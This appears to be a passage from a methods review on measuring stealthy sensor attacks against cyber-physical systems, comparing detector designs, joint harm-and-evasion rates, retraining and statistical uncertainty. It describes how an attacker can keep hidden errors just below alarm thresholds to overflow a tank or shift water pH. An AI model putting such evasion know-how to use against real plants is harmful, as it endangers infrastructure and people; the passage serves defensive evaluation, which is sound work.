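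Suppose a detector forecasts the level of a water tank from the last reported level and the known flow. If it raises an alarm only when a single residual exceeds 3, an attacker can add an error of 3 at every step, because each forecast starts from the previous false reading. After 100 steps the reported level is wrong by 300. Suppose instead that the detector adds up the sizes of the residuals, subtracts 1 at each step and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 5. The attacker can then add 6 at the first step but only 1 at each later step, for an error of 105 after 100 steps. These two settings may have different false-alarm rates, so a fair comparison needs the whole curve of error against false-alarm rate.

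Urbina and colleagues tested the idea on a room-sized water treatment plant. Their linear model of the water's acidity detected every crude attack, but that detection rate did not indicate how much damage an attacker could do while staying below the alarm threshold. Such an attacker could push the pH below 5, low enough to damage the plant, in less than three minutes. With a more detailed nonlinear model, doing so took more than five minutes.

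A hidden error of 0.3 m was enough to make the plant's water tank overflow. Checking each residual separately could prevent this only with a very low threshold and many false alarms. A cumulative test could prevent it with a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

Forecasting a signal with the help of a closely correlated one also reduced the deviation an attacker could hide in data from a working water utility. The researchers assumed that the attacker controlled only one of the two signals, so the benefit could disappear if both were compromised.

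Cumulative tests did better than separate checks at the plant, at the utility and in a simulated power grid. Separate checks did better only in the grid simulation, and only when false alarms came less than 0.04 minutes (2.4 seconds) apart, so this exception has little practical importance.

The measured impact may be too low because the simulated attacker takes the largest permitted step each time without planning ahead. Measuring impact and measuring false alarms also require different data. Urbina and colleagues consider real operating data best for counting false alarms and simulations best for launching attacks, because flooding a working plant is unsafe.

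### What later work kept and changed

Later studies kept using the trade-off between false alarms and undetected harm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* uses it to compare chi-square and CUSUM tests. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) also tunes the detector by its mean time between false alarms, but proposes changing the threshold at random from one period to the next so that an attacker who doesn't know its current value can't aim just below it.

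The rule that the attacker must cause no alarms has been harder to defend, because complete silence can look suspicious, as *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) and *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) both note. How soon silence becomes suspicious depends on the detector's threshold. If false alarms occur independently and 170 minutes apart on average, the chance of no alarms without an attack is 79% over 40 minutes and falls to 5% only after about eight and a half hours. If each ten-second window instead has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of no alarms falls to 5% in under ten minutes.

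*Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calculates how long a system can stay safe under an undetected attack, rather than the size of the deviation, so engineers know how soon they need to respond. The attack margin in the Melbourne study is also related to the 2016 measure, but it compares detectors at one false-alarm rate instead of along a curve.

An attacker may also do more harm by accepting some risk of detection. *Performance and Resilience of Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (2019) gives an example in which small attacks rarely set off the alarm but did little harm. Large attacks usually set it off, and the system then limited the damage. The attack with the greatest expected impact had a 30% chance of detection. A measure limited to attacks that set off no alarms would exclude this attack.

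### Harm without an alarm

Separate success and evasion rates, like the efficiency and concealability scores, don't determine how often an attack both fools the model and avoids the alarm on the same window. Suppose attacks A and B each fool the model on 80 of 100 windows and avoid the alarm on 60. Each cell below lists the number for A first, then the number for B.

| | No alarm | Alarm | Total |
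|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 60 / 40 | 20 / 40 | 80 |
| Right answer | 0 / 20 | 20 / 0 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Attack A causes 60 undetected errors and attack B only 40, although their separate rates are identical. In general, with success rate $s$ and evasion rate $e$, the joint rate $j$ can be anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\; s + e - 1) \le j \le \min(s,\; e)$$

Multiplying the two rates gives 48%, but this assumes that success and detection are unrelated. Larger changes tend to make both more likely, so the true figure will often be closer to attack B's. A paper can avoid this by reporting the detection rate among successful attacks, which is 25% for A and 50% for B. The joint rate is then the success rate multiplied by the share of successful attacks that go undetected.

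As with success rates, the count should leave out windows the model already got wrong. In the hydraulic study, Chebolu and colleagues also leave out windows the detector had already flagged. They test every attack on the same cases and report harm, alarms, and harm without an alarm separately.

A joint rate per window can overstate the success of an attack that spans several windows. If each of ten windows has a 90% chance of avoiding the alarm, and the chances are independent, the whole attack avoids it only about 35% of the time. A claim about a minute-long attack should therefore be based on how many whole minutes pass without an alarm.

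### Retraining the detector

Detection rates also depend on whether the attacker or the defender acted last. If an attacker tunes a change against a fixed detector, a low detection rate shows that the attack can evade that detector on first use. But a defender who later finds some of the altered recordings can retrain the detector on them, and the published concealability scores don't cover that case.

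A fair test would retrain the detector on attacked recordings from some people and evaluate it on new attacks against recordings from others. It would also have to reset the threshold to give the original false-alarm rate, because retraining can change the scale of the scores.

If detection rose from 10% to 85% after the detector was retrained, the attack would be stealthy on first use but a poor choice for repeated use. Both figures are worth reporting. The attacker could also adapt to the retrained detector, so a comparison should give every attack the same number of rounds of retraining and adaptation.

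### How many independent windows there are

Because the activity recogniser's windows overlap, 500 of them from one continuous recording cover only about eight and a half minutes, the length of about 50 non-overlapping windows. A success rate of 90% therefore has a 95% interval of about ±8 percentage points, rather than the roughly ±3 it would have with 500 independent windows.

Separate windows from the same person aren't fully independent either. If $n$ windows come in groups of $m$ per person, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of windows is

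$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

With ten people and 50 separate windows each, even a correlation of 0.1 between windows from the same person makes the 500 windows worth only about 85 independent ones. One way to allow for this is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole people at random, with replacement. With only ten people, the resulting interval will still be rough.

Overlap can also cause a problem when researchers split windows at random between training and test data. Nearly identical windows can end up in both sets, which makes the detector look better than it is. Chebolu and colleagues reduce this problem by assigning contiguous blocks of hydraulic cycles to each set.

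Testing two attacks on the same windows can make a comparison much more precise. Suppose the first attack causes undetected errors on 40 of 100 independent windows and the second on 48. If each attack were tested on a separate set of windows, the difference of 8 points would have an interval of about ±14 points. On shared windows, the uncertainty depends on how many windows have different outcomes for the two attacks. If the second attack succeeds on the same 40 windows as the first and on eight more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the second succeeds on 28 windows where the first fails, and fails on 20 where the first succeeds, the difference could easily be due to chance.

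The Melbourne study uses this kind of pairing. On slow ramps, the twin with the conservation law had a median delay seven hours shorter than that of CATCH, a neural detector, but results varied by about that much between training runs. On matched attacks of the simpler kinds, the twin was faster 71% of the time. The significance test assumes those attacks are independent, which is probably too optimistic, because each type of attack started at 200 random times over two years and ran for up to a week, so many must have overlapped.

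False-alarm rates need confidence intervals too. Urbina and colleagues counted false alarms at the water tank over eight hours, so their average of 170 minutes between false alarms is based on only about three alarms. With so few, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about one hour to 13 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 independent clean windows with no false alarms, which is more than eight hours of recording if each window lasts ten seconds.

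### What a stealth claim should report

The example column describes an invented attack on the activity recogniser's ankle gyroscope.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | method, and the data used to set it | z-scores from the training data |
| Window | $T$, $D$ and the time between windows | 500 × 23, one second apart |
| Energy | total and RMS on matched windows, or a success curve | energy 115, RMS 0.1 |
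| Worst channel | its RMS and SNR | RMS 0.28, SNR 11 dB |
| Allocation | share on each sensor, against an even split | 100% on the gyroscope, against 13% |
| Detector | type, what the attacker knew, measured false-alarm rate, result after retraining | chi-square test known to the attacker, 0.1%; detects 20% before retraining and 70% after |
| Joint outcome | harm without an alarm, with an interval that allows for overlap | 40% of windows, 28–52% when resampled by person |
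| Viewing conditions, if the claim is about people | display, task, viewers and $d'$ with an upper limit | 23 traces on one screen, no original shown, 20 technicians, $d'$ of 0.3 and at most 0.7 |
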